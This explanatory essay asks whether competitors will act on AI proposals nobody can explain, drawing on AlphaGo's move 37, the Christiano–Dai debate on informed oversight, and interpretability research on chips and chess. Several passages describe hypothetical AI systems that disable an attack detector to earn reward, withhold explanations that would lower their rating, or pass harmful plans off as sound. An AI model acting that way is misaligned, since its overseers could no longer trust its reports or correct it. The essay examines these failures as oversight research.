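# Competitive pressure to act on AI decisions that no one can explain

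## What was move 37, and what worry does it illustrate?

An AI system can propose an action that works, by whatever measure people use to judge it, even though no one can say why it works. Whoever decides on the proposal can reject it and lose the benefit, or accept it without understanding it. Competition adds pressure to accept, because a rival may do so. The worry is that firms and states will rely on good results and carry out plans that nobody has examined, and that some of those plans will contain something harmful that the results do not show. People often illustrate this problem with a single move in a board game.

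In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game. On the 37th move of the second, played on 10 March, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. They use it nearer the edge, but traditionally thought that on the fifth line it gave the opponent too much territory between the stone and the edge.

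Michael Redmond, the professional commenting in English, lifted the stone off his demonstration board and looked around as if to check that he had the right point. A day later he said, "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it," according to a Manning book on Go programs. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* collects more reactions from a documentary about the match. One commentator called the move "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo. He recalled thinking: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." Lee took twelve minutes to reply by one account and nearly fifteen by another. He resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

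People often attach the figure of one in ten thousand to move 37. According to Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human player was to choose that point. It measures how surprising the move was, not how good it was or whether it could be explained. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game four, which helped him to his only win. Simpson treats move 37 as the move that won game two, but later and stronger Go programs rate it as a good move that hardly changed either side's chances.

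### How AlphaGo chose it

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 chose moves without checking them all. DeepMind trained the program further before the Seoul match, so some details may have changed.

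The program narrows its choice of moves with a policy network, a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a second copy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program acts and gets a numerical reward for the result, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The reward measures how well an attempt turned out but contains no information about why.

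AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every point before the end of the game. The second copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in a day, then beat the copy that only imitated people in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind then had it play 30 million more games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from the position alone, with a single number as its output.

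A tree search puts the parts together. AlphaGo simulates many continuations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One of them, Q, is the average result of all earlier simulations that passed through the move. The other is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has neglected:

u = c × P × √(simulations through this position) ÷ (1 + simulations through this move)

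Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5 for the match with Fan Hui. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it with the value network and by quickly playing the game out with a cruder policy. It averages the two scores and adds the result to the record of every move on the path. When the simulations are finished, it plays the move they visited most often.

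The formula helps explain how a program could choose a move that it rates as nearly inconceivable for a human. The probabilities P came from the copy of the policy network that imitates people, so the one in ten thousand was presumably a value of P. An untried move with that value gets a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1. After a million simulations the bonus is 0.5, and the search is likely to try the move. From then on, the choice depends increasingly on the simulation results rather than on what a human would play.

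AlphaGo chose the move for its expected outcome only in the sense that the simulated games and the value network pointed to a win. Style and margin of victory did not count. As Simpson notes, a 90% chance of a narrow victory beats an 89% chance of a crushing one. DeepMind could inspect the simulations and the network's estimates. For one position against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues print the estimated winning percentages, the share of simulations that each move received and the sequence of play that the program expected. These figures show how highly the program rated each move, but they don't include what a teacher would tell a pupil, such as which groups of stones the move connects or what it threatens.

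### Opaque actions

Three terms help apply the example beyond Go. The *rationale* of an action is the set of considerations that actually make it work, as distinct from a story told about it afterwards. An *opaque action* is one that an AI system proposes and whose rationale no responsible person can follow when they must accept or refuse it. The *overseer* is the person, group or assisted process that accepts, refuses or rates the system's actions. The match in Seoul had no overseer in this sense. A person placed AlphaGo's stones where the screen showed them, and Simpson remarks that trust played no part in the event.

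The *measured outcome* of an action is the result that people record and use to judge it, such as a win, a profit or a passed test. *Selection by results* means keeping or repeating actions because their measured outcomes were good, without examining why. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning is a pure case, since the algorithm strengthened whatever moves had occurred in won games. The engineers did a little of this themselves. They kept a weaker network that imitated people because it guided the search better than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. They had this result before they had a reason for it, and the reason they gave was a conjecture: "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves". Few people would object to this, and much good engineering is done the same way.

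*Side content* is anything an action does or contains that the measured outcome does not record. Go has very little of it. One example is the margin of victory, because AlphaGo's reward did not depend on it.

An overseer may be unable to follow an action because the process behind it is too complex. The designers of the value network, for example, can read every weight in it and still be unable to explain, in terms a player would use, why it scores one position above another. Simpson calls machine judgement from such black boxes "alien".

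Even when each step is simple, there can be too many steps, or they can happen too fast, for a person to oversee. Anyone who plays Go could follow one of AlphaGo's simulated games, but a single processor thread played out about a thousand of them a second from an empty board, and the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that has to hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while a sailor holds down a button to approve the firing. The sailor reviews none of the shots, even though the reason for shooting at an incoming drone is easy to understand.

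Other systems are hard to explain because someone has chosen to keep them secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, discusses COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts consult in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it when ruling on the tool. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but only with written warnings and never as the deciding factor. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access. Research that Rost cites found that it predicts barely better than untrained volunteers.

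Secrecy, volume and complexity call for different remedies. A court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. An overseer can address volume with more time, more staff or checks on a sample. Neither approach does much about complexity, since disclosing a neural network yields a very long list of numbers. Rost argues that opacity changes in kind as systems outgrow the people who supervise them, and that at the far end, where a system can detect a test and adjust its behaviour, even full access to its weights and training logs does not solve the problem. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone. Whether or not his ordering holds up, it is useful to separate the problems that disclosure solves from those it does not. The hard part of the worry about move 37 comes from complexity and volume.

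The timing of an explanation matters as much as the source of the opacity. Fan Hui said he changed his mind about move 37 after about ten seconds, and he later said that "with this move, all the stones played before worked together." If he is right, people can find at least part of the rationale once they have seen the move and have a reason to take it seriously. His explanation may also be a story that fits the move because the move won. Either way, it came after the move was played. A later explanation can teach players and help assign blame, but it cannot inform the decision to act. Simpson gives a military case in which a system advises a commander to send a tank into a town where any manual would call for infantry on foot. There may be a perfectly good reason: the system's intelligence picture shows almost no enemy infantry nearby, and only a tank is fast enough to dislodge the enemy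 from positions that would close off a crucial bridge. The commander could grasp that in a minute if somebody told her. But if the assessments behind the advice stay hidden until the tank has to move, the advice is opaque to her when she must decide whether to follow it.

### From the game to the argument

Go is about as harmless a setting as one could find for actions that no one can explain. Silver and colleagues treat it as a game of perfect information in which each move has one fixed effect, one player's gain is the other's loss and only the final result is scored. The rules cover everything a stone can do. The players agree beforehand that only winning matters, so the measured outcome is the one people want. Moves also have no effects off the board, so if move 37 had been a blunder, DeepMind would only have lost a game. Simpson points out that the decision to maximise the chance of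 winning, rather than some mixture of chance and margin, mattered little in Go, but that the choice of what to optimise is likely to matter a great deal in an unbounded, real-life setting.

A winning record in Go doesn't prove that a program is sound. AlphaGo lost game four, and researchers later found serious flaws in other strong Go programs. Such failures can eventually show up as losses in a program's record, but side content does not show up there, however long the record is.

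The argument that people draw from the example comes in four claims.

1. Some of the best actions available to firms and states will be opaque.
2. Rivals will use them anyway, under *competitive pressure*: the loss an actor expects, relative to its rivals, if it declines a method that they use.
3. Good results do not reveal side content.
4. Harmful side content can therefore pass unexamined, unless something offsets the pressure.

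Simpson defends versions of the first two claims for military command. He expects AI advice to bring the largest advantage when it recommends something no human officer would have, which he calls "unpredictable brilliance", and he concludes that commanders have a duty to follow such advice once their own forces know that it brings better results. He then turns to who bears responsibility and does not reach the third claim, but he does supply a good example of it. He observes that a surprising plan almost inevitably puts some soldiers at greater risk than a conventional plan would, even if it lowers the total risk, and that the soldiers affected may not be able to see this. If headquarters records only whether the mission succeeded, the shift of danger from one unit to another is side content.

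The first two claims need evidence, and move 37 provides little for either. It shows that a program can find a good move that experts cannot immediately explain, but not that the best moves are generally like that. Only one company was involved, playing for publicity and a prize, so the match shows nothing about how rivals behave when refusing to act on opaque decisions would lose them a market or a war. The third claim is true by definition, since side content is whatever the measurement leaves out. It is still unclear how often side content includes anything harmful, and whether a later measurement would reveal the harm before it became serious. The fourth claim is only that harm *can* pass, not that it is likely to, and it would be false if overseers could reject opaque actions without losing much.

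## Why not reject every action whose rationale no one can follow?

An overseer could refuse every opaque action. That would be an easy answer to the worry about move 37 if it meant giving up little. In a 2018 interview, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working at OpenAI, gave an example of what an overseer might give up. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences. If they reject it because they don't understand it, Christiano said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

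If they approve the design, they will find out whether it works only after they have built it. Even if the beam reaches its planned energy, they will know little about what else the design contains.

Rejecting every action whose rationale no one can follow means giving up all the ones that would work, in physics and in every other field where people use the system. Turning down a single accelerator design looks safe because that wider loss is not counted. Christiano also thinks rivals would not hold back in the same way, which would make the loss harder to bear.

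The word "permanently" matters because if people could later learn to follow the argument, perhaps with better tools, refusing would only delay the accelerator. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, pressed Christiano on this point in a long online discussion about how to reward AI systems. William Saunders, who had written about Christiano's proposals, joined in. Dai repeatedly suggested simple ways for the overseer to escape the dilemma, and Christiano explained why he thought they would fail.

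### Refusing now and strengthening the overseer later

Dai first asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action it did not understand. If the rating also serves as the reward in training, a low rating discourages similar proposals. Dai accepted that this would limit the system to the overseer's level, but he thought that was fine because the overseer could be made stronger later.

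He was referring to Christiano's own plan, iterated amplification. At the start of training, a person is more capable than the AI system and can judge what it does. As the system improves, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and this team oversees the next round of training, which produces better assistants for the round after that. By the end, the person does very little and copies of the system do most of the overseeing.

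Christiano replied with a hypothetical action X that has good consequences for reasons that are hard to discover. He found it plausible that people's own intelligent behaviour depends heavily on regularities of this kind. An overseer who refuses whatever it does not understand could not let the system take X. Amplification might not help the overseer understand X until the system is much more capable, and by then there will be a more sophisticated action Y that the overseer must refuse because only a still more capable system could understand why it works.

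This argument is about what might happen, and Christiano presented it that way. It requires that finding a good action remain easier than discovering why it is good, at every level of ability. If explanations soon follow discoveries, as Fan Hui's may have after move 37, refusing an action until it is explained only delays it. The delay can still put someone with rivals at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than permanently giving up a whole class of actions would.

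One reason to expect a lag is how these systems acquire knowledge. Here, a system "knows" any information that training has left in its network and that affects its choices, whether or not anyone can state it. Dai suggested giving the overseer the training data as well. Christiano agreed that this offered some hope, but he saw no guarantee that an overseer working through the data by explicit steps would find everything the system had learned from it.

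Making the overseer stronger can also make it less secure. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes two kinds of overseer. The "high bandwidth" kind is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task, looks at as much of the material as time allows and delegates parts of it. The more copies of this overseer work on a problem, the more likely it is that one will encounter something that corrupts its judgement, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, and pass it on to the others.

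Christiano's remedy was a "low bandwidth" overseer, which sees only inputs from a set small enough for researchers to check for attacks beforehand. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders calculates that these sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English prose. People often have knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task, and Saunders notes that not all of it can be divided into pieces this small. The overseer would have to do without the knowledge that can't be divided, so it would be weakest at judging actions whose rationale is hard to put into words, which are the ones in dispute. Saunders thought that other techniques might recover the lost performance, but he became more nervous about the plan.

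Christiano also says that the plan aims only to produce a system as capable as some known system built without these precautions. This explains why he was unwilling to settle for refusal. If a competitor's system takes action X and his does not, his plan has failed to meet its aim. An overseer who did not need to keep up could refuse many more actions.

### Asking the system to explain itself

Dai's second suggestion was to have the system explain each action, which the overseer could use as a hint when judging it. This would deal with many of the easier cases. For example, the commander whose system advises her to send a tank into a town only needs to be told what the system's intelligence shows.

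Christiano saw two problems. The first is that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and a system rewarded for approval has no incentive to give one. A second system could be trained to argue the other side, an approach called debate, but Christiano said it was still a question whether this works. The second problem is that a system can learn regularities from its training data that are too complicated for any hint to convey.

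In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers how to fix the incentives. Christiano had raised the possibility of training a system to choose an action and an explanation together, with a reward equal to the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders points out that this scheme has a problem whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

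Suppose an overseer would give an AI's action 8 points without an explanation. A full explanation earns 3 points for being informative, but it reveals a flaw that lowers the action's own score to 2. The total is then only 5 points, so training favours withholding the explanation. A larger bonus for informative explanations would reverse this result, but it could also make a flawed action with a lot to disclose score higher than a sound one with little to disclose.

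Another participant in the discussion described a more extreme case, in which a system considers only plans that look good to the overseer and come with a normal explanation, and picks the one that best serves some harmful goal. Giving confusing actions low ratings would not stop this system, and neither would asking for explanations, because its plans are not confusing and already come with explanations.

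Dai answered that further training should replace such a system with a similar one that cared more about looking good and less about the harmful goal, because that one would get higher ratings. The other participant agreed that this was true in theory but said that reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best possible system. Dai instead feared that a system trained hard enough to look good would exploit faults in how the overseer evaluated it.

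They also disagreed about how well real life supports this. The participant offered lobbyists and spies as examples of people who get harmful plans past those who are supposed to watch them. Dai pointed out that a lobbyist knows details the politician doesn't and has more time for the issue, while an amplified overseer sees everything the system sees and has more computing power. The participant accepted that the comparison was imperfect and was unsure what would happen when the overseer was more powerful. The example shows that an action with a plausible explanation can still be unsafe, but it gives no reason to think that training often produces systems with harmful goals.

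### Letting the overseer see that it works

Dai then suggested a looser standard. He said that by "understand" he had meant only that the overseer could see for itself that the action was good, whether or not it could say why. The system could explain an action just by inviting the overseer to look at the results. In the accelerator case, the physicists might build a small version and test it.

Christiano objected that if the overseer accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the system may again know something the overseer does not, including why an action that looked good was bad. He had in mind a system that defends a computer network and earns its reward when no attack is visible. Such a system could also earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack.

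Dai and Christiano turned out to have been picturing different overseers. Dai had assumed *approval in advance*, in which the overseer accepts an action only if it can itself foresee that the action will turn out well. Christiano had proposed this in earlier work on "approval-directed agents", in which a person rates a system's actions and gives no credit for good consequences that the person cannot anticipate. He acknowledged that such a system would therefore fall short of the best possible one. Christiano was now picturing *approval by results*, in which the overseer lets the action go ahead and bases its rating on the measured outcome.

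In the accelerator case, approval by results rewards any design that does well in the tests, including one that does well by interfering with the instruments. Approval in advance rewards only designs that the physicists judge to be good before anyone builds them, so a design gains nothing by fooling the instruments unless it also fools the physicists. However, this method also fails to reward good designs whose merits the physicists cannot see. Some researchers who favour approval in advance openly accept that they would lose some very good plans because no one can understand them. They think this is probably worthwhile for systems far beyond human ability.

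Christiano explained that Dai had taken two separate points of his for one. The first was that approval in advance isn't competitive unless the overseer can foresee what the system can foresee. The second was that rewarding results, the obvious way to make it competitive, isn't safe.

He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear rule. Any action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't, and nobody can rule out others they haven't noticed. This is equally true of an accelerator designed entirely by people. Following a rationale is also a matter of degree, since a physicist may follow nine steps of an argument and take the tenth on trust. An institution that wanted to refuse opaque actions would have to decide how much understanding is enough, and a strict enough standard would forbid much of what it already does.

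### People also act on what worked before

Dai turned this into a proposal that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the idea itself. It would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences it had not foreseen, but the same would presumably happen if it made the decisions alone.

Christiano said no, arguing that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, unless they find a great action by luck or run a very powerful search. He finds powerful searches frightening for the same reason. Suppose one candidate action in a million would get a top rating only because the overseer misjudges it. Someone who thinks of ten ideas has about one chance in 100,000 of thinking of such an action. A search through ten million candidates will find about ten of them, and may well choose one because they get top ratings. An overseer that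 reliably judges its own ideas can therefore be unreliable when judging the winners of a search.

Later in the exchange, however, Christiano conceded that overseers sometimes expect an action to turn out well because similar actions have done so in the past, and he called this "an important kind of reasoning that you can't just leave out". An overseer that left it out would lose competitiveness, but one that kept it would face the risks of approval by results even if it rated every action beforehand. Approval in advance is therefore less distinct from approval by results than it first appears.

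Dai pointed out that this applies to people too. He imagined someone working without AI who has an imperfect detector of network attacks and tries various protective measures. One of them happens to blind the detector, so it reports no attacks, and the person uses that measure more and more without understanding why it "works". Dai asked how this fitted with Christiano's claim that people understand their own sophisticated decisions, and he got no answer.

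Dai's point holds. People rely on past success all the time, so this reliance cannot be what sets AI systems apart. Christiano's reply still leaves two differences. An AI system can search through more candidates than a person can, and it may have information about an action's faults that the overseer lacks.

### Informed oversight

Christiano wanted to avoid the choice between approving blindly and refusing. He thought this required *informed oversight*, the overseer's ability to get all the information the system has about how good its proposed action is. The overseer could then approve actions like X without taking their results on trust. He also considered informed oversight necessary for giving the right rewards and for adversarial training, in which researchers look for situations that would make a system behave unacceptably and train it not to.

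Under the definition, the overseer has to know which facts bear on the action but can leave much of how the system works unexamined. For example, a computer using linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a straight line to data, finds the best line much more easily than a person could by hand. But the line probably contains no fact that is hidden from someone who has the data.

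Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, states the condition formally. A system A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). The true value of the action to the overseer is U(y). The entry requires B(y) to be an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict any error in the rating. In symbols, for every action y that A might choose,

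E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]

where E_A is the average that one should expect given everything A knows. If the condition holds, the action with the highest expected rating is also the one with the highest expected value, so a system that pursues ratings does what the overseer wants.

Suppose instead that the system can choose between two accelerator designs. The overseer correctly rates the first, a conventional design, at 5. The second would be a disaster, with a true value of −10. The system has information that shows this, but the overseer doesn't and rates the design at 8. A system trained to maximise its rating will propose the second design. If the overseer could get this information from the system, it would rate the design at −10, and the system would no longer have an incentive to propose it.

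Arbital notes that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is cleverer than the system in general, and one of Christiano's early examples helps explain why. An overseer wants a system to create original art but cannot tell original work from plagiarism. If the system has copied an obscure picture, it has the information that would expose the plagiarism, and even a brilliant overseer might search for a long time without finding it. Christiano told Dai that the overseer has to be more capable "in the stronger sense of knowing every particular thing the agent knows."

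The LessWrong copy of the entry *informed oversight* considers the obvious remedy of giving the overseer access to the system's thought processes, so that the overseer can use all the information the system has. The overseer would then need to understand something about how the system's mind is built, and access to a neural network's internals does not by itself provide that understanding.

Even perfect informed oversight would not guarantee that an action is safe. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, another of Saunders's essays, repeats Christiano's goal that the system maximise U "to the best of A's ability." If neither the system nor the overseer has any evidence of a flaw, the system can meet this goal and the accelerator can still fail. Training might also produce, by chance, an action that triggers a fault in the overseer's judgement, even though nothing in the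 system represents it as a trick. Informed oversight would prevent only failures where the system has relevant information that the overseer lacks.

### What stayed unresolved

Dai asked why the system should learn from ratings. If an amplified overseer can do the task well, the system could learn to imitate it, and nobody would have to judge strange proposals. Saunders answered that when computing power is limited, finding an action that the overseer approves of may be much easier than imitating the overseer. He added that imitation might not remove the problem. If the overseer found its action through a large search, the action might look good and still be bad, and the system would learn to reproduce it.

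Christiano agreed with Saunders that the point was to stay competitive, but Dai was not persuaded. He thought people choose reinforcement learning because they have nobody to demonstrate the task, because ratings are easier to collect than demonstrations, or because they want to exceed the demonstrator. None of these seemed to him to apply when the overseer could already perform at the level wanted from the system.

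It was also unclear whether the overseer would need too much computation. If it needs ten times as much as the system, using it on every action multiplies the total by eleven, while using it on one action in a hundred adds only 10%. Christiano therefore wanted to call on the overseer for fewer than one action in ten. He thought even a tenfold slowdown might be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning. Dai doubted that a system trained with such an overseer could keep up with one trained on a simple reward, because it might have to consider fewer candidate actions and choose among them with cruder rules of thumb. Neither had evidence to settle the question.

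Dai also asked for an example of how refusing actions the overseer does not understand would make a system uncompetitive, but Christiano did not give one in the exchange. Action X is a placeholder and the accelerator is imaginary, so neither shows how much an overseer would lose in practice by refusing.

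## Do the best-performing actions have to be unexplainable?

Engineers already have designs that work for reasons they can't explain, although the particle accelerator in Christiano's example is imaginary. If the best actions are usually like this, refusing opaque actions means giving up a lot of performance. The loss is much smaller if people can find the reasons once they look, or can find another action that does nearly as well and is easy to understand.

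### Chip layouts that defy intuition

A wireless chip contains transistors and passive structures, which are pieces of metal whose shapes determine how high-frequency signals pass through them. Engineers usually start from a textbook template and adjust its dimensions. A group led by Kaushik Sengupta, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton, instead divides a structure's area into a grid of tiles and has a computer choose which tiles to fill with metal. The resulting layouts look like QR codes.

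A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ layouts, or about 10⁹⁷, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of work the group published in 2024, describes how the group searches these layouts. The group trained neural networks to predict a layout's electromagnetic behaviour from a picture of it. A program then generated 4,000 random layouts, kept the ones whose predicted behaviour came closest to the target, altered them at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. The program designed a chip 300 micrometres square in about six minutes, where traditional methods would have taken 21 days. The group manufactured a handful of the designs, which performed much as the networks had predicted.

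Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, had already used one such layout in a power amplifier, the part that strengthens a signal before transmission. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz, delivered between about 47 and 89 milliwatts, and turned 16% to 24.7% of the power it drew into added signal power. They argue there is no reason to expect the best possible structure to resemble the templates engineers start from. According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), the group's designs are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips. A public-private consortium has given the group and its partners nearly $10 million to automate more of the work.

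The group could simulate what any layout would do, but it lacked an explanation in engineers' terms, such as which patch of metal stores charge and which path delays the signal. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He added that the method also produces faulty designs, which people still have to correct.

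### Knowledge that machines have and people lack

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws two overlapping circles, H for the knowledge and concepts that people have and M for those that machines have. Most research on explaining AI looks only at the overlap. Kim is interested in M − H, the knowledge and concepts that only machines have, and she puts move 37 there.

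She compares it with the Korean word *jeong*, a non-romantic affection that grows over time and is stronger than liking but weaker than love. A foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully. Similarly, an overseer might need new concepts before any explanation of a machine's action made sense.

Kim says people can perhaps explain move 37 in retrospect, in pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalise it, which would mean recognising other positions where the same idea applies. This is a good test of whether an explanation is more than a story, because someone who knows why an action works should be able to predict where else it would work and what would make it fail.

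Mathematics also gives a reason to doubt that every good design has a short explanation. An 18 by 18 layout can be written as a string of 324 ones and zeros. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of ones and zeros have 100 digits or fewer, so at most one layout in 2²²³ can have a description that short. Almost all layouts therefore have no description much shorter than the full list of their tiles. If the best layout a search finds is one of these, nobody can summarise it exactly.

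However, an explanation only has to identify the features that make the layout work, and many tiles may make no difference.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people give up too early on interpretable models, which make predictions in a way people can follow, for example by using a short list of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She singles out a chart from DARPA, a US military research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain but isn't based on any data.

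Her later work gives a reason to expect good interpretable models. Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, start from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. They call this collection the Rashomon set. If L(f) is the error of a model f on the training data, and f* is the best model of the kind under consideration, the set contains every f for which

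L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. Suppose the best model for predicting which borrowers will repay is right 85% of the time, and the lender can tolerate losing half a percentage point. Every model that is right at least 84.5% of the time is then in the set. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, report that a large Rashomon set must, under weak assumptions, contain a simple model. Roughly speaking, simple models are scattered among the complicated ones, so a big enough region of good models will include some of them.

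The evidence is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column means something, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. Rudin and colleagues cite studies from 1993 to 2023 that found no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for this kind of data. COMPAS, the secret sentencing tool, is consistent with this, since it predicts barely better than untrained volunteers. Rudin also says that when people use models to learn about their data, more interpretability can lead to better accuracy. This is presumably because someone who can read a model can notice its mistakes.

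The case is weaker for images. A single pixel means very little, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She claims only that researchers can build in "some forms" of it without losing accuracy. Her example is a set of image-recognition networks that classify a picture by comparing it with known cases and perform as well as unrestricted networks. Such a network can show which case a picture resembles, but it doesn't provide a rule that someone could follow from start to finish. Chip layouts and Go positions are more like images than like tables of borrowers, whose columns someone chose because they seemed to matter.

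Competition also makes the tolerance ε important, because the simple model in the result about Rashomon sets is only nearly as good as the best one. A hospital might give up half a percentage point of accuracy for a risk score that its doctors can check, but a trading firm might not if a rival could make money from the difference.

### What engineers found when they looked

Zhou and Sengupta returned to the Princeton layouts in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (November 2026). They write that engineers know these structures work but that how they work "has received little study", a weaker claim than Sengupta's earlier remark that humans cannot understand them. Rudin describes a similar habit in machine learning, where researchers who believe in the trade-off don't try to build an interpretable model.

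Zhou and Sengupta gave 22 layouts, as text, to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, with no calculator or other tools. They asked it to turn each layout into an equivalent circuit, a diagram of standard components that would behave the same way and that an engineer can check. The model traced the main connections correctly in every layout. Its predictions of how the computer-optimised designs would respond to signals were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess. It put features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended operating frequency of five of the eight optimised designs.

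Five of the layouts were random patterns, which almost certainly have no short description. The model predicted their behaviour better than that of the optimised designs, with an average error of 0.15. A layout that can't be summarised tile by tile can evidently still behave like a fairly simple circuit, so the counting argument is weak evidence about whether people can understand why a design works.

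The model then had to repair seven optimised designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles and run five simulations on each. It improved all seven, and five then met the specification. In one design, it found a large patch of metal connected only to the ground and changed two tiles to connect the patch to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.456. The share of available signal power lost fell from about 17% to 10%. An explanation invented to fit the design would be unlikely to predict the effect of a change so closely. Across all the edits, the model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall 21 times out of 26.

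These are small tests, with one run per design. Zhou and Sengupta also didn't compare the repairs with a simple search given the same number of edits and simulations, so the repairs alone don't prove that the model's readings were needed. Still, the designs had seemed beyond human understanding, and the readings cost only about $2.20 each and took a median of 16 minutes.

Some designs may allow only a partial explanation. In *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, Park and colleagues (2025) study similar layouts for guiding light, which even experienced designers find hard to interpret. They map the pixels that most affect a device's predicted performance. A manufacturer can use such a map to see where precision matters, but not why. In her talk, Kim gives a reason to be careful with methods that score individual pixels. She and her colleagues found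 that some of them produced almost the same picture after a network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. Park and colleagues say they validated their own method experimentally.

Understanding can also lead to a better design than the search found. *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (Lalanne and Miller, 2026) describes a component for augmented-reality displays that should scatter light of one wavelength arriving from many angles and let other light through. A team that included Miller first had a program optimise a pixelated surface. Its designs scattered a suitably narrow band, but only for light arriving within 12 degrees of straight on. The team then used known physics to design a structure with two adjustable parameters, which worked up to 45 degrees. However, this structure scattered more unwanted light and scored worse than the program's designs on the measure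 the program had been optimising.

The team found that the unwanted light resembled reflections between two parallel surfaces, which a separate anti-reflection coating could reduce. With the coating, the simple design beat the program's designs on every measure. A search that was free to add a coating might have found the same answer, but someone would first have had to think of giving it that option. Lalanne and Miller expect people's understanding to remain an advantage "at least for a few years". They compare this period with the ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, when people working with computers played the best chess.

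### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is well suited to studying whether people can learn what a machine has learned, because its best players are easy to identify and test. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that much of its internal representation nonetheless corresponds closely to human chess concepts.

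Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Kim, looked for the rest in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They first compared how AlphaZero's network represents positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the representations of its own games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those of the human games spanned 7,857. The team treats this as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that human games don't.

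To find these ideas, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the worse one at every step. They kept a direction only if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions and was explained better by AlphaZero's own games than by human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

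Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody named or explained the ideas to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

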